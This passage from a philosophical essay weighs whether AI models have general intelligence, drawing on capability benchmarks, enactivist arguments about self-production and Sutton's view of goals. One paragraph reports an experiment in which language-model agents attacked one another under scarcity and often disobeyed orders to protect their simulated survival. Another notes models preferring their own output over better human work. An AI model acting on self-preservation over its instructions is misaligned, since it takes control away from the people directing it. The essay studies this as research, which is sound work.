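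Changing the weights cannot make memory a constitutive requirement, because high scores in other domains can always make up for a zero in one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses averages that high scores cannot dominate. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one very low score drags down the result. GPT-5 got 100% for working memory with text, 0% with sound, 25% with images and 50% with combinations of these. The ordinary average is about 44%, but the paper's geometric mean is 1.9%. (An exact zero would make the result zero, so the calculation evidently replaces it with a tiny number.) Yet one kind of memory can be useful without the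 others, since a deaf person who can't remember a tune may have an excellent memory for text. Such a low score would make more sense if each kind were useless alone.

The choice of abilities also affects the result. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its generality score. A machine with perfect reasoning and no sensorimotor ability would score 50%. Applied to people, the formula would have lowered Hawking's score as his illness progressed, though his thinking did not get worse.

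*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the models of 2025 fail Hendrycks and colleagues' definition because it requires them to match an educated adult across the whole profile of abilities. Most educated adults would fail too. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a score of 100% as mastery of everything they test, and a person born deaf could lose the 10% for auditory processing and another 2% for auditory working memory. If people have general intelligence, it cannot require a full range of abilities. It can require no more than most of the main ones, and nobody has shown exactly how many.

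### What has changed since 2025

The totals of 27% and 57% describe models that are now old, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only those two. Other tests show that some of the gaps have narrowed. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this skill to ARC-AGI-3, the test that uses unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives both of those 2026 models scores below 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

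AI agents have also become much better at paid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave them real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and the best agent succeeded at 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the score is the share of projects on which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

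Fable 5.2 therefore still fell short on more than half the projects. But an architect would probably fail most of the animation projects. The index compares one system with many specialists, so it demands more breadth than anyone expects of one person. In another way, it demands less than a job does. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over an entire profession.

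In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried to get closer to a real job by testing models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Models had to gather background information and use tools, and the staff graded them as they would grade a colleague. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

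In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

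These weaknesses are mostly in judgment, which the tests in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework barely measure. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, had a similar impression. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes asking the model to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. The model studied the keyboard's existing software to learn how to operate the lights and the knob, then wrote six games that ran on the first try. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks the remaining unevenness is hard to describe because it no longer consists of simple errors.

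### What uneven ability shows

People call a profile like this "jagged". Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 in total, because the small ones still count. Researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse when word problems contained irrelevant remarks like the one about size.

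One could conclude from such failures that the model never had the ability. Someone who understands the kiwi problem knows that the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, so a model that gets it wrong may only have been matching the question to familiar ones. A model can score well without having the ability being tested. Mitchell describes a network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly by detecting whether the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often included one with malignant lesions. GPT-4 also did far better on programming problems from before its training data ended than on later ones, which suggests that many of the earlier problems were in its training data.

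Mitchell's own conclusion is weaker. She says that any internal models of the world these systems have are "not like ours". This allows for an ability that works differently from a person's and fails in different situations.

People also fail on reworded problems. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants have to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most get it wrong. But when Richard Griggs and James Cox gave people a puzzle with the same logic in 1982, about checking whether drinkers in a bar were old enough for beer, nearly three quarters got it right. Psychologists conclude that people reason better about some subjects than others, not that those who fail with letters and numbers can't reason.

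A failure on a reworded question is therefore good evidence that an ability is unreliable, but weaker evidence that it is absent. One way to tell the difference is to see what restores the ability. If a model solves the kiwi problem once someone warns it about irrelevant details, it could do the arithmetic but had misjudged which details mattered. If it still fails after many hints, it more likely never understood the problem. The Apple results also come from older models, and we can infer little from them about a system that has since proved new theorems.

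Human abilities are uneven too. Some people can't recognise their relatives' faces but are otherwise capable, and no one masters every subject, as Chen and colleagues point out. AI models also differ in their strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

But Mitchell points out that being good at one thing predicts being good at similar things much better in people than in AI. Reynolds likewise says that a person's abilities are uneven but tend to go together. This makes a human exam a risky way to test a machine. An employer can reasonably assume that a job applicant who can explain a legal case will notice when two documents contradict each other, but would have to check this separately for a model. The difference affects how far people can trust a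 system on untested tasks, and perhaps whether its intelligence is general, but the system still has the abilities it has shown.

### Learning after deployment

The zero for memory storage is harder to dismiss than a weakness in hearing or drawing, because people acquire most of their other abilities by learning and remembering. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so it can retain only what fits in the current session or what the scaffolding saves as notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that feeding a model ever longer records takes a lot of computation, can overload its attention and won't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest a module that would keep adjusting the weights as the model works.

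Even a temporary record can greatly improve a model's performance. Buntz reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between calls. The weights were the same, so much of the model's apparent inability to solve the games came from losing its earlier reasoning. This shows that memory helps within a task, but not that the model had become better at games in any lasting way.

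Reynolds thinks tests should also check whether abilities last. He imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning and only 30% on similar problems a day later. This could happen if the first score depended on material in the session that was no longer available the next day. But a model with fixed weights has the same trained abilities a year later, whereas many adults who once passed calculus could not pass it today. Such a model is, however, very bad at adding to what it learned in training.

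Whether a system that doesn't retain what it learns is less intelligent, or only less useful, depends partly on whether one judges intelligence by learning or by doing. If two systems solve the same problems today but only one retains what it learns, the other may be worse at both learning and doing after a year of work. So a lack of lasting learning can limit intelligence, especially in fields where expertise takes years of practice. It doesn't show that a system has no intelligence, just as amnesia doesn't show that a person has none. Reynolds's claim that lasting memory is constitutive of intelligence is more plausible for general intelligence, since a system without such memory could not learn anything that can only be learned slowly.

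Notes make the question harder, because it is unclear whether they are part of the system or an outside aid. Reynolds asks whether an aid extends what a system can do or only substitutes for something missing. Notes can easily supply facts, such as a client's taste in punctuation, but it is less clear that they can supply skill. For example, a tutor with perfect notes on every pupil might remember every name but teach no better after ten years.

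An experiment could help settle this. Two copies of a model could do the same kind of work for a month, one keeping notes and the other starting afresh each day. Both would then attempt problems that the notes do not cover. If the copy that kept notes did better, its notes would have given it some skill as well as facts, and it would be hard to deny that the model and its notes had together learned something lasting. If the two did equally well, Hendrycks and colleagues would have a stronger case that notes only make up for the lack of a real memory.

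## Whether intelligence needs a system that sustains itself

Even a model that remembered everything it learned while in use would depend on people for electricity and new chips, whereas *E. coli*, which has almost no intellectual range, builds and repairs itself. Some defenders of the agent view think this difference matters more than any gap in a machine's abilities. They argue that a thing that does not have to sustain itself has nothing to gain or lose, so it has no reason of its own to notice one feature of the world rather than another.

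### How a cell makes itself

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making", in the early 1970s. Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components. These components must keep regenerating the network that produced them, and must also mark the system off as a distinct unit. A living cell does this in a loop:

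1. Metabolism, the cell's network of chemical reactions, turns nutrients into proteins, fats and other parts.
2. Some of these parts assemble into a membrane around the reactions.
3. The membrane stops the molecules from drifting apart, so the reactions can continue.

*The embodied transcendental* describes a mathematical model by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart that reduces the loop to a few chemicals. Molecules of A pass through a membrane made of C, and the membrane helps pairs of them combine into B. The C molecules gradually decay, leaving holes, but a molecule of B that touches the edge of a hole turns into C and helps close it. The system collapses if repair falls behind decay and the holes become too large or too numerous.

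A car also contains many linked processes, but Maturana and Varela point out that none of them makes car parts. Similarly, a robot vacuum cleaner maintains its energy supply by driving back to its charging station, but it does nothing to rebuild its factory-made motor and battery. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, add that a robot is the same system whether it is on or off, whereas an organism dies when its processes stop.

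That contrast has exceptions. Fertility clinics store human embryos at −196 °C, where metabolism practically stops, and some have grown into healthy children decades later. So an organism can pause, but only under special conditions, because a cell that stops working at ordinary temperatures soon falls apart, while a robot can sit unused for years.

Autopoiesis defines life as self-production, without reference to goals. Maturana and Varela call living things machines and think the same organisation could exist in other materials. They also think purpose is something observers add when they describe a system. To link self-production to intelligence, other writers had to argue that things matter to a system that produces itself.

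### From staying alive to being intelligent

The philosopher Hans Jonas compared an animal with a torpedo that seeks its target. Both sense and move, but the torpedo exists whether or not it does anything. An animal has to keep going in order to exist at all, and Jonas concluded that it therefore has a concern, which is to continue. His idea leads to an argument about intelligence:

1. A self-producing system will cease to exist unless it keeps working.
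2. So events can be good or bad for it.
3. So some features of its surroundings matter to it.
4. Picking out what matters is the core of intelligence.
5. Nothing else has stakes of its own.
6. So nothing else is intelligent.

Much of the work on this argument comes from enactivists, who think of cognition as something an organism does while maintaining itself in its surroundings. One of them, Ezequiel Di Paolo, saw that self-production was not enough to reach the third step. A system either produces itself or it doesn't, so by that standard every event short of death is equally good. He added a second condition, adaptivity, which means that the system must be able to detect when it is approaching the limit of what it can survive and act to move away from it.

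Suppose a cell can survive an internal salt level between 2 and 8, and the level is 6 and rising. A cell that is tough but not adaptive does nothing different, and dies if the level passes 8. An adaptive cell detects the rise and starts pumping salt out. At level 6, a rise and a fall matter differently to the adaptive cell, even though it is still alive in both cases.

The philosopher Evan Thompson argues from life to cognition in five steps, which Froese and Ziemke adapt. On his account, life is self-production plus adaptivity. Self-production gives the system an identity, and if that identity regulates itself, it has a world in which some things are better for it than others. Having both is "sense-making", which is cognition. *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* similarly describes sense-making as turning neutral stimuli into distinctions that matter for the system's continued existence.

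The last of Thompson's steps is a definition, and someone who holds the capacity view will reject it. Froese and Ziemke's position is also more cautious than the six-line argument. They present self-production and adaptivity as necessary but not sufficient conditions, and concede that the link between metabolism and a meaningful point of view is not a matter of strict logic. They aim to explain natural minds, and accept that an engineer may not need either condition.

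Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, describes the idea as self-concern, a system's tendency to bring about states that allow it to go on maintaining itself. This doesn't require thinking about oneself; your body regulates its blood sugar while you think about something else. Sims lists three features that organisms need for self-concern: they control the flow of energy in and out, their surfaces carry information about both the outside world and their own condition, and their parts share a common fate, so that what harms the whole tends to harm the parts too.

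Sims imagines a robot that uses a network to recognise threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten. Sims thinks the robot lacks something central to basic intelligence. But a lung specialist who smokes can still be excellent at reading X-rays, even if we may call the smoking foolish. Sims's example shows that recognising a danger and avoiding it are separate abilities, and that the robot has only the first.

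### Jaeger's three differences

Jaeger applies this line of thought to AI in the most detail. He bases his case on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

The first is autopoiesis. An organism uses energy to build structures, such as enzymes and membranes, that direct how it later uses energy, and these structures collectively produce one another. A candle flame also keeps itself going by drawing in fuel, but it doesn't build its own wick. Jaeger argues that physical laws do not fully determine which structures an organism will build next, so its behaviour originates in its own organisation. The organism's first goal, staying alive, also comes from that organisation, while people supply an algorithm's goals.

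Jaeger accepts that a program could imitate self-production. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe had already simulated a minimal case on a computer in *Autopoiesis* (1974). But Jaeger thinks any such simulation would leave something out, and that today's AI models are not even attempts at one. Adding layers and parameters makes their calculations more complex, but does not make their parts produce each other.

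The second difference is that organisms fuse hardware and software. Engineers design computers so that one machine can run many programs, and running a program does not build the machine. A cell's genes resemble software because they encode proteins, but the cell needs some of those proteins to read its genes. A protein also has to fold into the right shape, which is not written in the genes and depends on chemical conditions throughout the cell. Jaeger infers that an organism deals with the world directly, through parts it has made. A program needs someone else to provide sensors, motors and rules for translating between them.

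His third difference uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, the rules define every possibility in advance. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and most problems do not come with a definition, so you have to work out what is relevant to a problem before you can solve it. A program could search for the relevant facts, but it would first have to know where to search, which depends on what is relevant, and so on without end. Jaeger thinks organisms avoid this regress because they have needs, and even a bacterium can tell food from poison.

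But evolution equipped the bacterium with suitable receptors, so it never had to work out which chemicals to detect and never faced the regress. Training may likewise equip a network to respond to some features and ignore others. Although a network runs on exact rules, the problems it works on need not all be exact, just as a sentence with clear grammar can have a vague meaning.

Jaeger also says that an algorithm has access to the whole of its small world. This is wrong about AI agents. An agent that starts work on a large collection of files sees only the ones it opens, and it has to decide which to open.

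### Jaeger's predictions and the record

Jaeger expected algorithms to beat people at well-defined tasks, including intricate proofs with many steps, so the length of Claude's Riemann proof doesn't refute him. Claude's short disproof for the invariant subspace problem is harder to reconcile with his view, because the hard part was finding the right construction. Jaeger also denies that algorithms can change their frame of reference or create new representations of what they know, yet Claude's unexpected choice of tools for Valiant's conjecture looks like a change of frame. Jaeger could reply that all of mathematics is a single frame, but by that standard human mathematicians don't change frames when they do mathematics either.

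Jaeger's claims about ambiguity have held up less well. He writes that a purely formal system has no double meanings, but current language models readily explain puns. He also says algorithms cannot deal with ill-defined problems, yet GPT-6 Astra did fairly well on the games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions. Jaeger could call these games small worlds because their designers fixed every rule, but the player doesn't know the rules, and working out what matters is most of the task.

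Paid work is closer to a large world. AI agents have improved greatly on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, although these are fairly self-contained. Epoch AI's tests are more like a real job, and their results partly support Jaeger. The models struggled to pick out the key findings of their research, which looks like difficulty with relevance. But Jaeger's argument implies that nothing can be relevant to an algorithm, and finding relevant things unreliably is different from being unable to find them.

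He is right that AI models act through equipment they did not build, but it is less clear that others must supply the rules for using it. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, worked out on its own how to operate Ethan Mollick's unusual keyboard.

Jaeger also predicted that if artificial general intelligence ever arrives, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Chen and colleagues think it has already arrived as software. Jaeger would disagree, because one of his requirements for general intelligence is that a system choose its own goals. He says a language model never will, because somebody else always gives it a task, and by his standard this would be true however well the model performed.

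Performance can therefore test one part of Jaeger's argument, the inference that a system that does not produce itself cannot use common sense, cope with ambiguity or find what is relevant. The record counts against the strong form of that inference. Performance cannot show whether a system's goals are its own, or whether a success is real intelligence or what Jaeger calls algorithmic mimicry. Nobody disputes the first two differences as descriptions, such as the fact that Claude does not manufacture its chips, so performance does not need to test them.

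### Having stakes and noticing them

Carbon monoxide is harmful, but it has no smell, so people can breathe it without noticing. An alarm can detect the gas, even though the gas does the alarm no harm. An enactivist will correctly say that the gas means nothing to the alarm. But the example shows that being in danger does not give a system the ability to detect the danger, and that something with no stakes can do some of the detecting.

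Di Paolo's concept of adaptivity is meant to close this gap, since an adaptive system must detect threats as well as face them. But engineers can also build machines that detect and correct problems. If the argument depends mainly on these abilities, self-production matters less to it than it first seemed to.

Bourgine and Stewart argue that self-production is neither necessary nor sufficient for cognition. They regard their chemical system as autopoietic, or self-producing, but not as cognitive, because they don't think it senses or acts in any meaningful way. They count an imagined robot that moves around a table without stopping or falling off as cognitive, although it does not produce itself. At the other extreme, Damiano and Luisi, in *Towards an autopoietic redefinition of life*, treat life itself as a process of cognitive interaction with the environment. Michel Bitbol and Pier Luigi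 Luisi hold that even minimal cognition requires both self-production and active exchange with the surroundings, a middle position that Froese and Ziemke broadly share.

Froese and Ziemke object to the table robot by adding a rule that it must stay on one side of the table. By Bourgine and Stewart's definition, the robot would stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, although crossing matters only to the experimenter. This is a good argument that the goal belongs to the experimenter, but a weaker one that pursuing the goal takes no intelligence. An examiner who bans calculators also imposes an arbitrary rule, and candidates can still find clever ways to work within it.

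### Is survival a special goal?

What counts as relevant depends on the goal. A lawyer who searches thousands of documents for the one that clears her client is looking for what matters to him, and a colleague who worked for free would have to find the same document. An enactivist can point out that the lawyer has stakes too, such as her fee and her reputation, and that she grew up as a living creature with needs. These may explain why she works hard, but they don't determine which document is relevant.

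Staying alive is a demanding goal because it never ends, it involves many different problems, and failure is permanent. Pursuing it could therefore be an excellent way to develop intelligence without being part of what intelligence is. People also reason well about goals that conflict with survival. A hunger striker can plan a campaign skilfully while risking her life for it. Sims can reply that self-concern works below the striker's conscious aims, since her body still regulates its temperature and blood sugar. But then self-concern does not explain what she finds relevant when she plans.

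Some human goals extend beyond the person's own life. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) compare a bacterium tracking nearby sugar with a person working to stabilise food prices over the coming century. They call the reach in space and time of the goals a system can pursue its "cognitive light cone". By this measure, the person's goal shows far greater intelligence, but pursuing it can't keep that person alive for the whole century.

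Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, keep the connection between intelligence and caring but loosen the one with survival. They use "stress" for the gap between a system's present state and its best one, "care" for concern with closing the gap, and "intelligence" for the capacity to find ways of closing it. A system can start to treat others' stress, like its own, as something to reduce. They think this expands its intelligence by giving it more kinds of problem to solve. Their definition applies to any material, so it does not restrict stakes to organisms. A defender of the original argument would have to explain why a gap that an engineer built into a machine is not the machine's own stress, and the answer can't simply be that the machine is not alive.

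Ishita (2026), in *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction*, suggests another broad condition, that robust general intelligence may require a system whose mistakes have consequences for its own "persistence or goal achievement". Ishita argues that a bacterium that mistakes poison for food may die, whereas a language model that invents a fact faces no consequences. But the goal part of this condition is much easier to meet than the persistence part. An AI agent that misreads an error message, for example, may fail to repair the program it is working on. A system can therefore meet Ishita's condition without having any stake in surviving.

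Ishita's evidence that present models lack something essential has also weakened. Progress on Chollet's puzzles, which had stalled, has since resumed. Ishita also cites the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" may be unable to say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who named the problem, also found that models can make the reversal when the original fact is in the prompt. The failure therefore seems to concern how training stores facts, not a general inability to understand that if she is his mother, he is her son. Nothing about it points specifically to a lack of stakes.

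### Patients on life support

Polio left Paul Alexander almost completely paralysed in 1952, when he was six. For more than 70 years, until his death in 2024, he depended on an iron lung, a sealed metal cylinder that moves a patient's chest by changing the air pressure around it. He learned to breathe without it for a few hours at a time, practised as a lawyer and wrote a memoir. Patients who rely on machines to clean their blood, or who receive all their food through a vein, also keep their intelligence if their brains are working normally.

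Enactivists reply that such a patient's cells still produce themselves. Alexander's machine moved air, but his own cells used the oxygen to build proteins and repair membranes. He also still had something at stake on life support, since a power cut could have killed him. Both points are correct. The case still refutes the claim that an intelligent being must keep itself alive without outside help, but it doesn't refute the claim that such a being must consist of living, self-producing parts. No human patient could refute the second claim, because a person whose cells have all stopped producing themselves is dead.

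Still, the reply moves the requirement from the person to the cells. Many of the cells of a patient in an irreversible coma also produce themselves, yet that patient cannot reason. The coma patient lacks a brain that works in the right way, which Alexander had. Self-production may be a background condition for both patients, like oxygen for a fire, but it does not explain the difference in their intelligence.

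Froese and Ziemke also note that biologists disagree about whether a whole animal is autopoietic or only its cells are. Varela responded to such problems with a wider notion, organisational closure, in which processes depend on one another and together form a recognisable unit. He applied it to the nervous system, the immune system and even social systems. Organisational closure would still let the requirement apply to the whole person, but because it does not mention molecules, it also leaves more room for an artificial system to qualify.

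### Why bacteria solve so little

Bacteria sustain themselves, as Claude does not, yet they face few problems, mostly the same ones their ancestors faced. Bruiger accepts that if intelligence is the ability to survive, all living things are "tautologically successful, therefore intelligent". A definition that every living thing meets just by living can't explain why a person can do so much more than a bacterium. Bruiger adds that general intelligence takes a lot of resources and evolves only where conditions are unstable enough to make it useful. If so, people stand out for the range of problems they can handle, which is what the capacity view measures.

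Most enactivists say only that self-production is necessary for intelligence, so a bacterium that produces itself but lacks intelligence would not refute them. *The Significance of Life in Grounding Cognition* (Papp, 2016) argues that only some living things have a mind in the narrow, familiar sense. Jaeger, too, denies that a single cell has cognitive abilities, although he thinks it has goals. On these views, intelligence requires self-production but comes mostly from things that build on it, such as nervous systems, learning and language. The disagreement is about whether these could produce intelligence in a system that does not produce itself.

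Natural selection works only on things that survive and reproduce, so any intelligence it produced had to belong to something with a life to lose. Jaeger cites the neuroscientist Paul Cisek, who describes the history of nervous systems as animals extending their control further and further into the world. This explains well where intelligence came from, but it makes having something to lose necessary only for producing intelligence, and people may already have met that requirement for language models.

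### Giving machines something to lose

If stakes help produce intelligence, engineers might make better machines by adding them. Sims recommends this and does not think the machine would have to be biological, but it would need processes that do a similar job to an organism's. Froese and Ziemke set a higher standard. They say labelling one of a robot's inputs "hunger" only adds another signal, and that the robot must be able to generate its own identity as a system. Engineers would have to create conditions in which such a robot could form and maintain itself, rather than assemble it from outside.

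Pezzulo and Levin offer a more detailed plan. They suggest that machines should have parts with some autonomy at several scales, grow by assembling active components, keep rebuilding their abilities, exploit the physics of their bodies, and let signals pass widely between parts and whole. One of their examples is the newt kidney, where eight to ten cells normally form the wall of each small tube. When researchers produced newts with enormous cells, a single cell bent around itself to make the same tube. Few machines could find another way to reach their usual result if their components suddenly changed size. Their proposal aims to make machines more flexible, so even complete success would mainly support a practical requirement.

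Engineers have begun to build robots that can add to their own bodies. In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues described robots built from rods with magnetic ends, which can join into larger shapes and take in spare rods. A pyramid-shaped robot added a rod, used it like a walking stick, and went downhill about two thirds faster. This is closer to a metabolism than recharging is, because the robot uses material from its surroundings to change its body, but the rods come ready-made. Bruiger also notes that an organism's cells maintain themselves, whereas a robot that can replace its parts may have parts that cannot repair themselves.

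Some direct evidence suggests that vulnerability can help a system learn. In 2022, Kingson Man, Antonio Damasio and Hartmut Neven reported on networks that classified images of digits and clothes. The images a network received could change its learning rate, so it had to classify them correctly to keep working well. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which image, these networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and the advantage was greatest when the changes came fastest. The result fits Sims's proposal, but the benefit may come from a learning rate that responds to events, which engineers could add to a network without making it vulnerable.

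In 2025, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami put AI agents based on language models into a simulated world where they used energy and died if it ran out. The agents could gather food, share it, reproduce or attack each other. Nobody had told them to value survival. When food was plentiful they often shared it and reproduced, but when it was very scarce, agents running on the strongest models attacked others in more than 80% of cases. The researchers also told agents to fetch treasure. All of them obeyed when the route had no poison, but compliance fell to as little as 33% when they had to cross a zone of lethal poison.

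These agents behaved as if they had something to lose, but their energy was a number in a program, and "death" left the underlying model unchanged. The models most likely picked up survival strategies from their training data, which is also the explanation Masumori and Ikegami favour. The experiment shows that a system can act to preserve itself without being self-producing, but not that the threat of death made the agents better at solving problems. Whether the agents that refused to cross the poison were more intelligent depends, as with Toda's Fungus Eater, on whether the aim was to stay alive or to get the treasure.

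## Whether intelligence needs goals of its own

Masumori and Ikegami's agents went after the treasure because the researchers told them to. For that reason alone, some people would say the agents weren't intelligent, even if their lives really had been at stake. On this view, something that only pursues other people's goals is a tool, however well it pursues them. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems have no meaningful agency because people set their "intentions" from outside. Yet engineers call many of the same systems highly autonomous. Both descriptions can be right because "autonomy" has three meanings.

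### Three kinds of autonomy

Something can be autonomous because it works without supervision, originates its own goals, or is the product of its own activity. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses the word only in the first sense, for how far designers intend an AI agent to operate without its user's involvement. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as a matter of degree, depending on several things, including how far a system directs itself and can look after itself. But a single scale would hide the differences between a thermostat, a chess program, a soldier and an AI agent.

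A thermostat can run the heating all winter unattended, but a householder chose the temperature and a factory made the device. A chess program picks every move itself, perhaps including moves no person would have considered, but its programmers gave it the aim of winning. A soldier who digs a trench while a sergeant watches has very little independence in his work, and somebody else decided to have the trench dug, but his body makes and repairs itself. By contrast, an AI agent that repairs software overnight works for hours without supervision, but people built every part of it.

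| | Works unsupervised? | Originated the goal it is pursuing? | Product of its own activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes, during a game | No | No |
| Soldier digging a trench | No | No | Yes |
| AI agent repairing software | Yes | No, apart from intermediate steps | No |

A soldier ordered to dig doesn't become less intelligent when he obeys, so an intelligent being can pursue somebody else's goal. A defender of the agent view can answer that the soldier can still form his own goals and already has some, such as getting home. Intelligence would then require the ability to form one's own goals, whether or not one is using it.

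The ability to originate goals is hard to define, because nobody originates all of their goals. To choose a goal for a reason, you must already want something. A student may choose medicine because she wants to help people, but she probably never chose to want that. If we keep tracing her reasons back, we eventually reach wants that came from evolution, upbringing or chance. Jaeger answers that an organism's first goal, staying alive, comes from its own organisation, but this makes originating goals depend on self-production. Without self-production, originating goals can only mean working out new goals from old ones, and revising or abandoning them.

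### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that large language models are a dead end. He starts from the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". The word "computational" excludes strength and equipment. If a weightlifter and an engineer both move a boulder, the engineer's calculation of where to put the lever counts as intelligence under this definition, but the weightlifter's strength does not.

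Sutton's argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.
2. Without a goal, no action is better or worse than any other.
3. A language model learns to imitate what people write, and has no goal.
4. So a language model is not intelligent.

He adds that a model without a goal can't learn from its conversations, because nothing in them defines the right thing to say.

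Patel objected that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton replied that this is not a real goal because it doesn't change the world, as predicting tokens has no influence on them. This is a fair description of pre-training, where the text already exists. But predictions can still be better or worse, and pre-training measures exactly how wrong each one is, so the second step does not exclude prediction. To exclude it, Sutton needs the further condition that a goal must concern one's effects on the world, and that condition is open to doubt. An astronomer needs intelligence to work out the age of a star, even though she has no effect on the star.

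Patel then brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said they seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton said that mathematics is different because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas a system has to learn from experience how the physical world behaves. In mathematics, he said, models can have the goal of finding a proof, and "they are in some way given that goal".

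This concession means that the third step fails for any model that is looking for a proof. By Sutton's own definition, Claude was showing intelligence when it worked on the invariant subspace problem. The concession is also hard to limit to mathematics. Post-training rewards models for programs that pass automatic tests, and an agent that repairs software changes a file, sees what happens and tries something else if the program still fails. Sutton could reply that the agent isn't learning from experience in his sense because its weights stay the same, but an agent can learn poorly and still have a goal.

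### Having a goal and originating one

Sutton thinks an intelligent system must have a goal, but it doesn't have to choose that goal itself. When Patel asked what a general learning machine should be rewarded for, Sutton said the choice is arbitrary. In chess the reward is for winning, for a squirrel it may involve nuts, and for animals in general it is for gaining pleasure and avoiding pain. He would also add a reward for understanding the environment better. Squirrels don't choose to like nuts, yet Sutton thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

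Sutton does want machines to be independent in judging what is true. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* (2001), he complained that researchers had not made AI systems responsible for themselves. In notes from the same month, he explained that a system can maintain its knowledge only as far as it can check it. A robot that recognises chairs by sight alone depends on people to correct it, whereas one that can also try sitting on things can discover its own mistakes. The robot can have this kind of independence even if an engineer decided that it should look for chairs. A list of principles on the same site describes every goal as maximising the total of a number that the system receives from outside, much as in Legg and Hutter's definition.

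A system with an assigned goal can still work out other goals that serve it. Sutton's best-known method, temporal-difference learning, shows how. The system keeps an estimate, $V(s)$, of how much reward it can expect from situation $s$ onwards. After each move it compares this with its estimate for the new situation, $s'$, and makes a correction:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,\big[\,r+V(s')-V(s)\,\big]$$

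Here $r$ is any reward received on the way, and $\alpha$ (alpha) sets the size of the correction. (Many versions also discount later rewards.) Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for winning and nothing before that. It rates a position at 0.5, captures a bishop, and rates the new position at 0.7. The difference is 0.2, so with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 0.52. The improvement also strengthens its tendency to make that kind of capture. The program therefore learns that bishops are worth taking, even though its programmers rewarded only winning. Sutton thinks that people use the same process to pursue distant aims, such as building a company over ten years, because each sign of progress rewards the steps that led to it.

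Writing on Daily Nous, Will Conner finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to novel situations and pursue them adaptively, and that language models could therefore never qualify. If he means intermediate goals, the requirement is reasonable, since a system that can't set itself a new target when its plan fails won't solve many hard problems. But AI agents routinely set themselves new targets in this way. If he means final goals, he needs a separate argument, because the usefulness of intermediate goals doesn't show that a system must choose its own final ones.

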